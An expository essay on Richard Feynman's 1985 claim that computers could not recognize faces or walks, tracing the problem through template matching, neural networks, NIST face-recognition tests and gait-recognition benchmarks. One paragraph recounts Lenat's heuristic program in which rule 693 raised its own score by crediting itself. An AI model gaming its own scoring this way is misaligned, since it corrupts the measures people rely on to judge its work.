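# Richard Feynman on pattern recognition as what 1985 computers could not do

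## What Feynman said about recognition in 1985

Pattern recognition means identifying a thing or person from an image, a movement or some other signal, even though no two examples of the same thing are identical. People do it when they pick out a friend in a crowd. Computers of the 1980s did it badly or not at all, and in two talks in 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman gave it as his main example of something people could do and machines could not yet do.

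Feynman (1918–1988) taught at the California Institute of Technology and shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on the quantum theory of light and matter. By the 1980s he was also heavily involved in computing. Mjolsness (2022), who was his teaching assistant, recalls in *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates* that Feynman taught a course on the physics of computation, consulted for a maker of parallel computers, and hoped that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, would succeed where other methods had stalled.

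### The two talks

Feynman gave the Nishina Memorial Lecture at Gakushuin University in Tokyo on 9 August 1985. Feynman's *The Computing Machines in the Future* (2008) prints the lecture and the questions that followed. He spoke about computer hardware, specifically machines with many processors, machines that waste less energy, and machines built from parts the size of atoms. He said he would not discuss smarter machines and that he disliked the name "artificial intelligence". Recognition came up only because a listener asked whether the computers he had described had anything in common with the nervous system. By the end of his answer, he said pattern recognition was perhaps more important for future computers than anything in the lecture.

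The other talk, which survives on video, was for people who did not work with computers. Technology Networks' *Richard Feynman* dates it to 26 September 1985. After Feynman explained what a computer is and does, a listener asked whether a machine would ever think like human beings and be more intelligent than they are. Two unofficial transcripts of his answer differ in small ways. Veisdal's *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) has him propose a procedure for recognizing "a jacket", while *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has "Jack", which is clearly what he meant.

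Feynman split the listener's question in two. He first considered whether machines would think like people, and said they would not, because engineers build with the materials they have, which do not include nerves. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and someone who wants to move fast over the ground will do better with wheels than by studying the cheetah. He expected thinking machines to differ from people in the same way, as they already did in arithmetic.

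Feynman said that whether machines would be more intelligent than people depended on what "intelligent" meant. They already beat most people at chess, and he thought they would one day beat everybody.

His "no" was therefore about method and set no limit on what a machine might achieve. Later in the same session he said it was very hard to define precisely anything people do that a computer would never be able to do. He also qualified his remarks about recognition. He said it was difficult for machines "at the present time", and in Tokyo he ended his remark about faces with "yet".

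### A very fast, blind filing clerk

Feynman thought "computer" was a poor name. He told the September audience that a computer "does not primarily compute", in the sense of doing arithmetic, but mostly files things (quoted in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture*). Danaylov (2013), in *Richard Feynman on How Computers Think [or Not]* quotes his shorter definition, a "very fast but stupid filing system". To explain it, Feynman described a file clerk who becomes steadily more stupid and faster, until the work is simple enough for an electronic circuit to do.

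Suppose a shop keeps one card for each customer, and the owner wants to know how many of them live in Osaka. A bright clerk can work from the question alone, but a dull clerk needs steps: take the first card, look at the third line, compare it with the word on this slip, make a stroke on the tally sheet if the two are the same, put the card back, take the next one. The dull clerk doesn't need to know that Osaka is a city. If the steps are broken down further, he doesn't need to know what a letter is either, as long as he can tell whether two marks match. He can't do anything that calls for judgment, but he never gets bored, and a circuit that does his job can go through the cards far faster than the bright clerk can.

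*Inside the Machine*, a textbook on computer hardware, adopted the idea. Its section *The File-Clerk Model of Computing*, named with Feynman in mind, describes a device that reads, writes, erases and rewrites numbers in different places, following fixed rules.

A computer therefore needs a list of steps exact enough to follow without judgment. Feynman called such a list a "definite procedure"; computer scientists call it an "algorithm". One of his examples was geometry. Once programmers had turned the search for a proof into a definite procedure, a machine could find proofs, though in a laborious and stupid way.

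Feynman showed both audiences what computers are good at by giving them a memory test. In September he said he would read out some numbers and wanted every other one back, in reverse order. He then made the task easier, asking only for the numbers in their original order, and read out fourteen digits. Nobody could repeat them. He said a computer could take 50,000 numbers, return them in any order or add them up, and store them for a long time. In Tokyo he said ten thousand numbers instead, and he switched into Japanese partway through reading the digits.

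Feynman then turned, a little wryly, to what people could do better than computers, since he thought people were always looking for one thing they could still do better than the machine. His examples were recognizing Jane as she walks down the street by "a certain kind of a wiggle", and recognizing Jack, too far off to see well, by the way his hair flips a little and something funny about the way the back of his head looks. He said that recognizing patterns was something "we have not been able to put into a definite procedure", though people did some of it "in a snap".

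Feynman's example in Tokyo was recognizing a face. He said that he could tell at a glance who somebody was, or that he did not know the person, and that nobody knew how to make a computer do this "even if it has seen many faces and you try to teach it". The task includes noticing that a face is a stranger's, which is harder than picking the best match from a list of acquaintances. Feynman counted teaching by example, as well as procedures that a programmer writes by hand, among the things that did not work yet.

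### Jack, dot by dot

In September he explained why, starting with the obvious proposal. A newspaper photograph consists of black and white dots, so a computer can store one as a long row of ones and zeros, and with enough dots nobody will see the difference. The proposal is to store many pictures of Jack, taken under many circumstances, and have the machine compare each new picture with them. This is the kind of work a filing clerk does. Engineers call the method template matching. The machine counts the dots that differ between the new picture and each stored one, then chooses the stored picture with the fewest differences.

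Feynman said the trouble is that "the actual new circumstance is different". The light, the distance or the tilt of the head may have changed, and the procedure has to allow for all of these changes.

A ten-dot picture is enough to show how badly the count can go wrong. Here 1 stands for a dark dot and 0 for a light one, and the top row is the stored picture of Jack. Jack then moves one place to the right.

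| Picture | Dots | Differences from the stored Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, as stored | 0101010100 | 0 |
| Jack, one place to the right | 0010101010 | 8 |
| A blank wall | 0000000000 | 4 |

Jack now differs from his own picture in eight dots out of ten, even though his features haven't changed. A blank wall differs from it in only four, because the picture has only four dark dots. A machine that follows the rule will therefore rate the wall as a closer match to the picture than Jack himself. The rule also fails in a room so dim that none of Jack's dark dots stand out from the background, because his row of dots is then identical to the wall's.

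A programmer can correct for the sideways step by having the machine slide the stored row along, one place at a time, and keep the best score. One place to the right, the differences drop from eight to zero, and the machine matches Jack again. But this takes longer, and each further kind of change multiplies the number of comparisons. For a coarse picture, 100 dots by 100, allowing for 20 positions across, 20 positions up and down, 10 sizes and 20 angles of tilt makes 80,000 versions. Each version has 10,000 dots to check, so one stored picture takes 800 million comparisons, and a file of a thousand pictures takes 800 billion. A machine that made a billion comparisons a second, which was supercomputer speed in 1985, would need more than 13 minutes to identify one photograph.

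A program that allowed for sliding, enlarging and tilting would still have dealt only with the easy changes, which move the dots in ways a programmer can state exactly. When Jack turns his head, one ear disappears, the other comes into view, and his nose covers a different part of his cheek. When the lamp moves, shadows appear that were in none of the stored pictures. In 1985 nobody had a rule that turned one picture of a head into all the others that the same head might produce.

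Feynman said that people could not find a definite procedure "that works at all", or at least not one that works "within a reasonable speed". These are separate problems, because the faster machines that were clearly coming in 1985 could speed up a working procedure that took 13 minutes but could not supply a missing one. When he talked about recognizing Jack and Jane, Feynman seems to have had both problems in mind, but mainly the missing procedure. With fingerprints, which he thought computers could almost match already, he complained mainly that the "blind filing clerk" was too slow.

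### Why nobody could write it down

Programmers could not find out how people recognize each other simply by asking them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had given a reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His starting point, quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, was that "we can know more than we can tell", and his first example was a face. We can pick out a face we know among a thousand others, even a million, but we usually cannot say how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

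This was a practical obstacle for programmers at the time, because writing a program meant telling a machine what to do. Long division is easy to program because people learn it as a list of steps, which a programmer can copy, but nobody learns to recognize their mother's face that way. If you ask people how they recognize Jack, most will mention his nose or hair, and that description will also fit a few thousand other men.

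Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on this example, and the theory is more open to dispute than the example. Preston (2022) describes the theory as an attempt to model all knowing on the way a figure stands out from its background, and argues that it suits some of Polanyi's problems much better than others. That criticism does not affect the point about faces, which anybody can test on a friend. But people may still follow a procedure that they cannot report. By Feynman's argument about aeroplanes, an engineer does not need that procedure and could use a different one, if somebody could find one.

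Polanyi's point does not explain why perception should be harder to program than, say, chess, where masters also have trouble explaining themselves. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, offered an explanation in his 1985 article *Robots That Rove*. He complained that programs for mobile robots are harder to get right than most, because a robot sooner or later meets exactly the combination of circumstances that its programmer did not plan for. Feynman's example of recognizing Jack involves the same problem, since each new picture differs from the earlier ones.

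Three years later, Moravec (1988) made the general point in *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers with relative ease, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left few descendants, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore see and move extremely well without noticing any effort, and they find arithmetic hard mainly because they are bad at it.

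In *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay, Moravec also tried to quantify the gap. He scaled up from the retina's work and estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion arithmetic operations a second, equivalent to ten thousand Cray supercomputers of the time. His example of the opposite extreme, where computers far outdo people, was calculating pi. William Shanks spent years on it in the nineteenth century and published 707 digits, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. The brain estimate is very rough, since it extends a figure for one thin layer of tissue to the whole organ. If it is anywhere near right, Feynman's complaint about speed was serious. A machine performing ten trillion operations a second would get through the 800 billion comparisons in the search for Jack in less than a tenth of a second.

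Not everybody in the field accepted that recognition was especially hard. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in a 1983 history of the subject that "a myth grew up" that higher human reasoning was fairly easy to automate, while abilities humans share with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. The Wikipedia article *Moravec's paradox* rightly quotes the passage as an early statement of the idea, but Newell was doubting it. He had some grounds for doubt. In 1983 machines reasoned like experts in only a few narrow subjects, so it was hardly established that reasoning was easy to automate.

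### Chess masters and Go

Feynman's own remarks on games bear on Newell's doubt, because he thought expert reasoning involved recognition too. Feynman told his Tokyo audience it was quite a surprise that machines could play chess better than almost everybody in the room. They did it by trying possible moves and replies, through millions of positions. A master, he said, looks at only thirty or forty before he moves, because he "recognizes patterns". On this view, the chess machine played well without doing what the master does, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In 1997, as Veisdal recounts, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, mostly by searching through possible moves.

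Feynman also spent a good part of the September session on a method between trying everything and seeing the pattern. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written a program that worked from rules of thumb, such as "try extreme cases". Whenever a rule helped, the program raised that rule's score and tried it earlier the next time. By Feynman's account, it won a naval war game in California two years running with fleets that no human player would have thought of. It also went wrong in ways that delighted him. One morning Lenat found that rule number 693 had reached a score of 999 out of 1,000, and that the rule was to always give the credit to rule 693. Feynman concluded that intelligent machines were getting close and were already showing the weaknesses one should expect of them. But Lenat's program could use the game's thick book of rules to work out exactly how good a fleet was, and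 there was no such book for recognizing Jack's head.

Go was the game in which trying possibilities failed. Its rules are simpler than those of chess, but a player has far more moves to choose from, about 250 in a typical position against about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means checking roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess and almost four billion in Go. Feynman said that machines "cannot look deeply", and so they played badly. They lacked the master's ability to recognize a pattern and know what to do about it. He gave the engineers in his audience an assignment: "Make a machine to play Go effectively."

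About thirty years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo still searched, but neural networks trained on a great many positions picked out the few moves worth searching.

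## Recognizing a face: the procedure that was learned instead of written

Networks like the ones that picked out AlphaGo's moves now recognize faces as well. Programmers tried other methods first.

In 1973 Takeo Kanade finished a doctoral thesis at Kyoto University on a program that matched photographs of faces without human help. It searched for the eyes, nose, mouth and chin using rules Kanade had written for each, measured the distances and angles between them, and compared the measurements. Kanade tested it on two photographs of each of 20 people, and at best it correctly matched the pairs for 15 of them. Programs in 1985 were not much better. Kanade had to decide which measurements mattered and then write rules for finding the corner of an eye in any photograph, which is a smaller version of the same recognition problem.

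In *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991), Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of MIT used statistics to choose which measurements to compare. Their program averaged a set of face pictures and found the few patterns of light and dark in which faces differ most from the average. Each pattern is called an "eigenface" because it looks like a ghostly face. Any face is roughly the average plus some amount of each pattern, so the program can compare faces using a short list of those amounts. On about 2,500 pictures of 16 people, it was right 96% of the time when the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted and 64% when the face changed size. Changes in size caused the most errors because the method lined pictures up dot by dot, so a larger face had its eyes where the stored one had its temples.

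### How a network learns Jack

A neural network also starts with the dots, as a list of numbers. Its first layer computes many small sums. For each sum, it multiplies the numbers for the dots covered by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after changing a negative total to zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's totals, and so on to the last layer, whose totals are the answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless.

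Training corrects the weights. Suppose one sum covers two dark dots, each counted as 1, with weights of 0.2 and 0.3. The total is 0.5 and the right answer is 1, so the error is 0.5. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplied. With a step size of 0.1, both weights go up by 0.05, which raises the total to 0.6 and reduces the error to 0.4. A weight on a light dot, counted as 0, would not change, because it added nothing to the total.

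With several layers, it is harder to know which weights to correct, because only the last layer has a right answer to compare with. Backpropagation, which Mjolsness derives in full, solves this by sending the error backwards. Each sum in an earlier layer receives a share of the error that depends on the weights through which it contributed, and the same correction then works there. The method became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, a year after Feynman's talks.

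A network could learn names this way, with one output for Jack and another for John, but somebody would have to retrain it for every new acquaintance. Google's FaceNet (2015), by Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin, avoids this by reducing each face to 128 numbers, its embedding. The distance between two embeddings works like the distance between two points on a map, with 128 coordinates instead of two. Training takes photographs three at a time, two of Jack and one of John, and the error for each trio is:

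(distance from Jack to Jack)² − (distance from Jack to John)² + 0.2

If the result is negative, the error counts as zero. Suppose the squared distance is 0.9 between the two photos of Jack and 0.5 between Jack and John. The error is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. The corrections pull the two photos of Jack together and push John's away until the squared distances are, say, 0.3 and 1.1, which makes the error zero. The 0.2 is a margin that makes a near tie count as a mistake.

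After training on many millions of trios, the network gives usable embeddings for people who appeared in none of the training photographs. An airport or a police force can run each photograph through it once and store the numbers. As Liguori (2026) notes in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, this creates a privacy problem because someone who obtains an embedding can turn it back into a face.

Feynman's filing clerk can do the rest by comparing the new card with the filed ones and picking the nearest. This is template matching again, but it compares numbers that barely change when the lighting does.

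A trained network is therefore a definite procedure in Feynman's sense, a fixed list of multiplications and additions, but nobody wrote the list. People wrote a short training procedure and collected the photographs, and training produced the weights. No programmer had to explain how people recognize Jack, which Polanyi thought people could not put into words, and programmers can't simply read the explanation off the weights afterwards. Feynman was right that people had not managed to turn recognition into a definite procedure, and for the most part they still haven't written one by hand.

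### Feynman's own plan

Feynman apparently wanted to try something similar. Mjolsness recalls that Feynman hoped to train, or perhaps evolve, a neural network with both vision and language. He called the machine "she" and imagined devoted scientists raising her like a baby, teaching her skills in the right order. Gerald Sussman, an MIT AI researcher on a long sabbatical at Caltech, thought this was a naive return to ideas from around 1960 that had not worked out, but Feynman thought Sussman's "problem is he knows too much".

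Mjolsness warns that he is relying on "decades-old fallible memory". He was hardly neutral, since he was a doctoral student of John Hopfield, who led the neural network research at Caltech. Douglas (2021), in *From Algebraic Geometry to Machine Learning*, remembers the same computing course and Sussman's visit, which supports the setting of the story but not the plan.

If the recollection is right, Feynman thought teaching computers was the way forward at about the time he told his Tokyo audience that nobody could yet teach one to recognize faces. The two views are consistent. The evidence available in 1985 favored Sussman, since neural networks had already disappointed people once. Mjolsness thinks the results from 2010 to 2020 decisively favored Feynman, though he adds that this could change again.

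### Unknown, or only too slow?

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories, including many breeds of dog. It offers a way to check whether computers in 1985 lacked the procedure or just the speed. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. Much of the field switched to neural networks as a result. AlexNet identifies kinds of things rather than individual people, but a face network does the same sort of arithmetic.

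The Cray-2, a supercomputer that came out in 1985, could do at most about 1.9 billion operations a second.

| Task | Operations | Time on a Cray-2 at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize one picture with the trained AlexNet | 1.4 billion | 0.7 seconds |
| Compare one face embedding with a million on file | 0.4 billion | 0.2 seconds |
| Train AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7.8 years |

Training AlexNet took an estimated 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The network went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, and each pass over a picture took roughly three times as much computation as recognizing it, because the error has to travel back through the layers.

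Eight years is optimistic. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards running at about a third of their top speed. A Cray-2 running at the same fraction of its top speed would have needed around 25 years for that one training run, and researchers had tried other designs before arriving at this one. They also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which people had gathered from the internet. Uncompressed, at the size AlexNet used, the photographs fill more than 200 gigabytes, while a large disk drive in 1985 held a few gigabytes.

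So a 1985 computer could have recognized things in under a second with the right weights, but it could not realistically have found them. The calculation suggests that Feynman's two complaints were connected, and that the procedure was missing partly because the machines were too slow to find it.

In his Tokyo lecture, Feynman described machines with many processors and warned that programmers would have to start again from the beginning to use them. The hardware that closed the gap in pattern recognition resembled those machines. Each of AlexNet's graphics cards had 512 simple processors, and Krizhevsky wrote new code for them.

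### Light, distance and the turned head

The best evidence on how well face recognition works comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' algorithms on photographs that the companies never see. It counts misses, where the system fails to connect two photographs of the same person, and false matches, where it connects photographs of two different people. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold gives more misses and fewer false matches, so either error rate means little without the other. For systems that only list the most likely candidates, testers use the rank-1 hit rate, the share of searches in which the right person comes first.

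Face recognition improved very fast for a few years. In 2018, an algorithm from the American company Rank One Computing missed 31% of the people it should have found in a file of 1.6 million, when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1% of searches. By 2023, the company's miss rate was below 0.3%, according to Grother, Ngan and Watson in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 NIST tutorial.

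Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, likes to show two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 could not match them. One gave the pictures a similarity score that 48% of pairs of different people would equal or exceed. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

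Lighting is now a modest problem. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, Grother (2026) described putting his own 2004 portrait into a file with 12 million other people and searching for it with other photographs of himself. A picture with his face in shadow brought up the portrait in first place. Bad exposure still causes misses, because a face recorded as a nearly uniform dark patch has lost its details. This happens more often to people with dark skin, which reflects less light.

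Distance matters because a face farther away covers fewer dots. In 2025 Grother reported high accuracy with 960-byte picture files of images 96 dots across. Accuracy clearly declined at 800 bytes or less. The coarse black-and-white picture of Jack, 100 dots by 100, would take 1,250 bytes. The small files depend on modern compression, and the JPEG format was not good enough.

Below some image size, the kind of error changes. A network trained on proper portraits can confidently match a tiny, blurred face to the wrong person instead of finding no match. In Grother's example, an image of 32 dots by 24 got a high score against a photograph of somebody else.

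In 1985 nobody had even a rule for recognizing a turned head. When Grother searched with a full profile and with a picture of his head tipped by 55 degrees, his portrait ranked first both times. He had shown the same successes in 2024, along with three pictures that still caused trouble. One came first but with a weak score, one reached 15th place with a single algorithm, and the last did not make the top 50.

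These are one man's photographs, chosen by him, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) reports that several algorithms reached a rank-1 hit rate of about 95% when matching frontal mugshots with profiles in a database of 1.6 million. On faces turned by more than 45 degrees, the error rates of the leading algorithms had fallen more than threefold in three years. Klare works for Rank One Computing, now called ROC, but took the error rates from NIST's published results.

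For ordinary mugshots, Klare found almost no improvement over the same three years. Grother (2025) likewise wrote in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* that the accuracy curve for mugshot searches "hits a wall". Both suspect that many of the remaining errors involve twins or mistakes in the records. For example, if a man is on file under two names, the test counts it as an error when an algorithm correctly matches the two entries.

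Face recognition systems can still improve on other tests. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of these systems, announced that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots. It also said that its new entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with pictures taken at the border. The announcement was advertising, but it reported results from a test that NIST ran.

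### Teenagers, twins and strangers

Grother attributes the remaining misses to very poor pictures, long gaps in time, childhood and injury. Recognition is especially difficult when people have grown up between photographs. An algorithm from the company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had first been photographed ten years earlier, as young teenagers. It did best with people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Some competing algorithms did much better than Clearview's with the teenagers.

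Identical twins cause false matches because their embeddings lie so close together that a threshold strict enough to separate them would also reject many genuine matches. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins.

Feynman also said that he could tell at a glance when he did not know somebody. Many police systems are not set up to do this. They return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however poor the scores. If the person is not on file, all eight are wrong, and an officer has to notice that. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face searches wrongly pointed to them.

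A threshold lets the system report that a face matches nobody, but the same threshold produces different false alarm rates for different groups. In one of Grother's examples, the threshold was meant to give a false alarm in about 1 search in 500. The rate was about 1 in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe and 1 in 16 for women born in East Asia, which would make the system nearly useless for screening those women without a human check.

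Miss rates differ between groups by a factor of about three, which Grother and colleagues attribute mainly to bad photography. False match rates can differ by a factor of a thousand even when every photograph is excellent, and they are highest among women, the elderly, and people of African and Asian origin. Grother and colleagues attribute this gap to how the algorithms were trained. A network learns to distinguish the kinds of faces it had to tell apart in training, and some algorithms developed in China have their lowest false match rates on East Asian faces. More varied training data should therefore help, and some search algorithms already keep their false alarm rates fairly even across groups.

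### People on the same test

People are worse at matching faces than they tend to think. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues showed several groups 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The score is the chance that someone rates a matching pair above a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for professional forensic face examiners. The best of four algorithms, from 2017, scored 0.96. By 2022, some algorithms were perfect on all 20 pairs, according to conference slides from NIST IFPC (2022). Twenty pairs are too few to rank algorithms that good, but enough to show that untrained people are far behind them.

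Human checking is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. David White and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick the right face from lists produced by passport software, or to say that it wasn't there. With adult faces, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

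Machines have clearly passed people at comparing unfamiliar faces. But Feynman knew Jack, and these tests used only strangers, so they did not measure whether machines are also better than people at recognizing a friend. Grother thinks people may still be better with pictures and videos of those they know well, with twins, and at ruling out a match because of some small feature. People can know only about 5,000 faces, however, whereas a computer's file can keep growing as hardware is added.

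### Machines that look at anything

A face network does only one job, whereas the machine in Mjolsness's story was to have both vision and language. Companies now sell general models that take in a picture and answer questions about it. These models can describe a street scene in detail, but at the start of 2026 they still failed at tasks that small children manage. BabyVision, a test published that January, consists of 388 visual puzzles that need very little language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. Those scores are almost a year old, and newer models may well do better. One likely reason for the gap is that these models do much of their reasoning in words, and the exact course of a tangled line is hard to put into words.

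## Recognizing a person by their walk or from behind

In his September talk, Feynman described recognizing two friends without relying on their faces. He knew Jane by a wiggle in her walk, and Jack by his hair and the back of his head, at a distance where little else showed. He took it for granted that people can do this. Psychologists had started testing the ability a dozen years earlier, and their results showed that people were worse at it than he assumed.

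### How well people do it

Testing whether people can recognize Jane by her walk alone is hard because they also see her hair, build and coat. In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson hid such cues by attaching small lights to a walker's joints and filming so that only the lights showed. Any single frame looks like scattered spots, but viewers see somebody walking when the film runs. Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978) put the lights on the shoulder, elbows, wrists, hip, knees and ankles, with none on the head.

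James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski had already used such films to test whether friends could recognize one another, in *Recognizing friends by their walk* (1977). Their viewers had little practice, and nobody told them whether they were right. Lander and Bennetts (2025) report in *Something in the way they move* that the viewers picked the right person out of six friends 38% of the time. Guessing would have been right 17% of the time, so seeing the walk helped.

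In a later experiment that Lander and Bennetts describe, people watched moving lights and tried to tell whether the lights showed themselves, a friend or a stranger. They were most accurate with themselves, at 69%, although few people spend much time watching themselves move. They also recognized friends at a rate better than chance. People were easier to recognize when dancing or boxing than when making quieter movements, which suggests that an ordinary walk is not a particularly good clue.

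Jane's walk was unusual, though. In *Dissociating gait from static appearance*, Simhi and Yovel used computer-generated people to test how much an unusual walk helps. They gave the same face and body a different walk for each viewer, so that a memorable face could not explain why viewers remembered a particular walk well. Fifty students each saw ten figures approach, once each, and then had to pick them out, in different clothes, from among ten new ones. For half the students, the figures also walked in the second round. The more distinctive the walk, the more often these students were right and the farther away they recognized the figure. Distinctiveness accounted for roughly 43% of the differences in accuracy between walks and 49% of the differences in distance. For the other students, who saw the figures standing still in the second round, distinctiveness made no difference to accuracy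 or distance.

With real acquaintances, the walk mattered much less. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues showed 25 psychology students clips from a cheap security camera at the University of Glasgow. The clips showed ten lecturers the students knew and five strangers coming through a door. Some clips had a black rectangle over the head, some had one over the body, and some replaced the movement with seven still frames. The students were only slightly less accurate when the body was covered or the movement removed, but they were extremely inaccurate when the head was covered. Burton and colleagues had expected the opposite because the faces in the videos were so coarse.

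People do turn to the body when the face is useless. Phillips, Rice and colleagues used face recognition software to choose photographs in which the face carried no usable information. People who saw only the face did hardly better than chance, while those who saw the whole person were accurate, and they were just as accurate with the face removed. Yet they reported relying heavily on the face, even though their eye movements showed them looking more at the body. Polanyi said that people cannot explain how they recognize someone, and the explanation these people gave was wrong.

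Feynman therefore probably overrated a person's walk as a clue. Somebody who is sure they knew Jane by her walk may have used her build, her hair or a blurred glimpse of her face. Still, none of these experiments shows that he was wrong about people recognizing friends at a distance, when all these clues are available together. None of them tested recognition from the back of the head alone.

Some experts try to identify people from their walk alone, because courts occasionally hear evidence about the gait of a figure on video. They have a written procedure of sorts, the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, which lists 113 features to check. According to *Forensic podiatry in the identification of gait by CCTV*, 14 experienced analysts used it on computer-generated walkers whose features the researchers had programmed, and identified about 75% of the features correctly. They were only describing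 the walks, not matching them to people.

### From a film to a list of numbers

A gait recognition program first finds the person in each frame and separates them from the background. Many programs then keep only a filled-in outline, with 1 for every pixel inside the body and 0 for every pixel outside, scaled so that the walker is always the same height. Others keep only a skeleton, the estimated positions of the joints, which is close to what Johansson's viewers saw.

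The program next combines the frames of a walking cycle, which is two steps and takes about a second. In 2006, Ju Han and Bir Bhanu published a simple method that averages the outlines. Suppose the cycle fills 30 frames. A dot in the middle of the chest lies inside the outline in all 30, so its average is 1. A dot that the swinging foot covers in nine frames gets 9/30, or 0.3. The result is a gray figure with a sharp trunk and smeared legs, and someone with a longer stride leaves a wider smear. Newer programs use a neural network to reduce the whole film to an embedding, which they then look up as they would a face.

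Sourabh Niyogi and Edward Adelson of MIT built one of the first programs to recognize people by their walk in 1994 and tested it on five people. In 2005, twenty years after Feynman's talk, Sudeep Sarkar and colleagues published the HumanID Gait Challenge, with 1,870 films of 122 people, 12 tasks of increasing difficulty and a basic program for others to beat. The program measured how well one series of outlines overlapped another, which is template matching with moving pictures. It ranked the right person first 78% of the time on the easiest task and 3% on the hardest. The tasks varied the walkers' shoes, the camera angle and whether they carried a briefcase, but accuracy fell most when the walking surface changed or months passed between the films.

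### Thousands of strangers

Neural networks became the main method from about 2019, when a network called GaitSet appeared, and researchers soon moved from laboratories to public places. *DPAGait* (2026) describes two large collections filmed in real-world settings: Gait3D, with 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras, and GREW, with 26,000 people. Researchers train a program on some of these people and test it on others. For Gait3D, *SilLang* (2026) reports using 3,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing.

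| Program | Rank-1 on Gait3D | Rank-1 on GREW |
|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| GaitBase (2023) | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| CoD² (2025) | 78.3% | 81.2% |

The first two rows come from *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* and the last from *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025). Progress may be slowing, since *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) used a rather different method and got almost the same results, 76.7% and 81.0%.

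Scores are higher on laboratory films such as CASIA-B, an older collection of 124 people filmed from 11 angles, including from behind. In *Identity World Model*, Ye, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested their program IDWorld on CASIA-B without training it on any of those films. The rank-1 hit rate was 98.6% for people walking normally, 98.1% when they carried a bag, and 79.2% when they wore a coat. The Gait3D and GREW scores hardly test the effect of clothing, because, as *BarbieGait* (2026) points out, clothing varies little in those two collections.

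### The walk or the clothes

A long coat hides the legs and changes the rest of the outline. A bag adds a bulge and may stop one arm from swinging. A camera at the side shows the stride clearly, but from straight ahead the legs barely change the outline, and from above the shoulders cover them. On one collection that includes steep camera angles, the program Ye and colleagues started from scored 87.2% overall but only 40.1% when the camera looked straight down. Darkness keeps the program from finding the outline in the first place. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2025) reports a hit rate on a collection of 1,050 people of 91.1% in normal conditions, 64.0% with changed clothing and 28.2% at night.

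These failures leave open what a successful network has learned. If Jane wears the same red coat in both films, a network that sees color can do very well without learning anything about her walk. A collection called CCPG makes it possible to check, because its 200 people changed outfits between films. Ye and colleagues list these rank-1 hit rates:

| Program | Only the bag changed | Whole outfit changed |
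|---|---|---|
| PiT (2022), made to match pedestrians by appearance | 91.0% | 41.0% |
| CoD² (2025), outlines only | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| BiggerGait (2025), color video | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| IDWorld (2026), color video | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| IDWorld, trained on another collection | 95.8% | 39.4% |

PiT had mostly learned to recognize people by their clothes. The later programs did much better, except in the bottom row. There, IDWorld's main training came from a different collection, and it did about as badly as PiT did with a new outfit, even though Ye and colleagues had tuned part of it on other people from CCPG. IDWorld had learned to ignore the kinds of clothing change it trained on, but that ability carried over poorly to new kinds.

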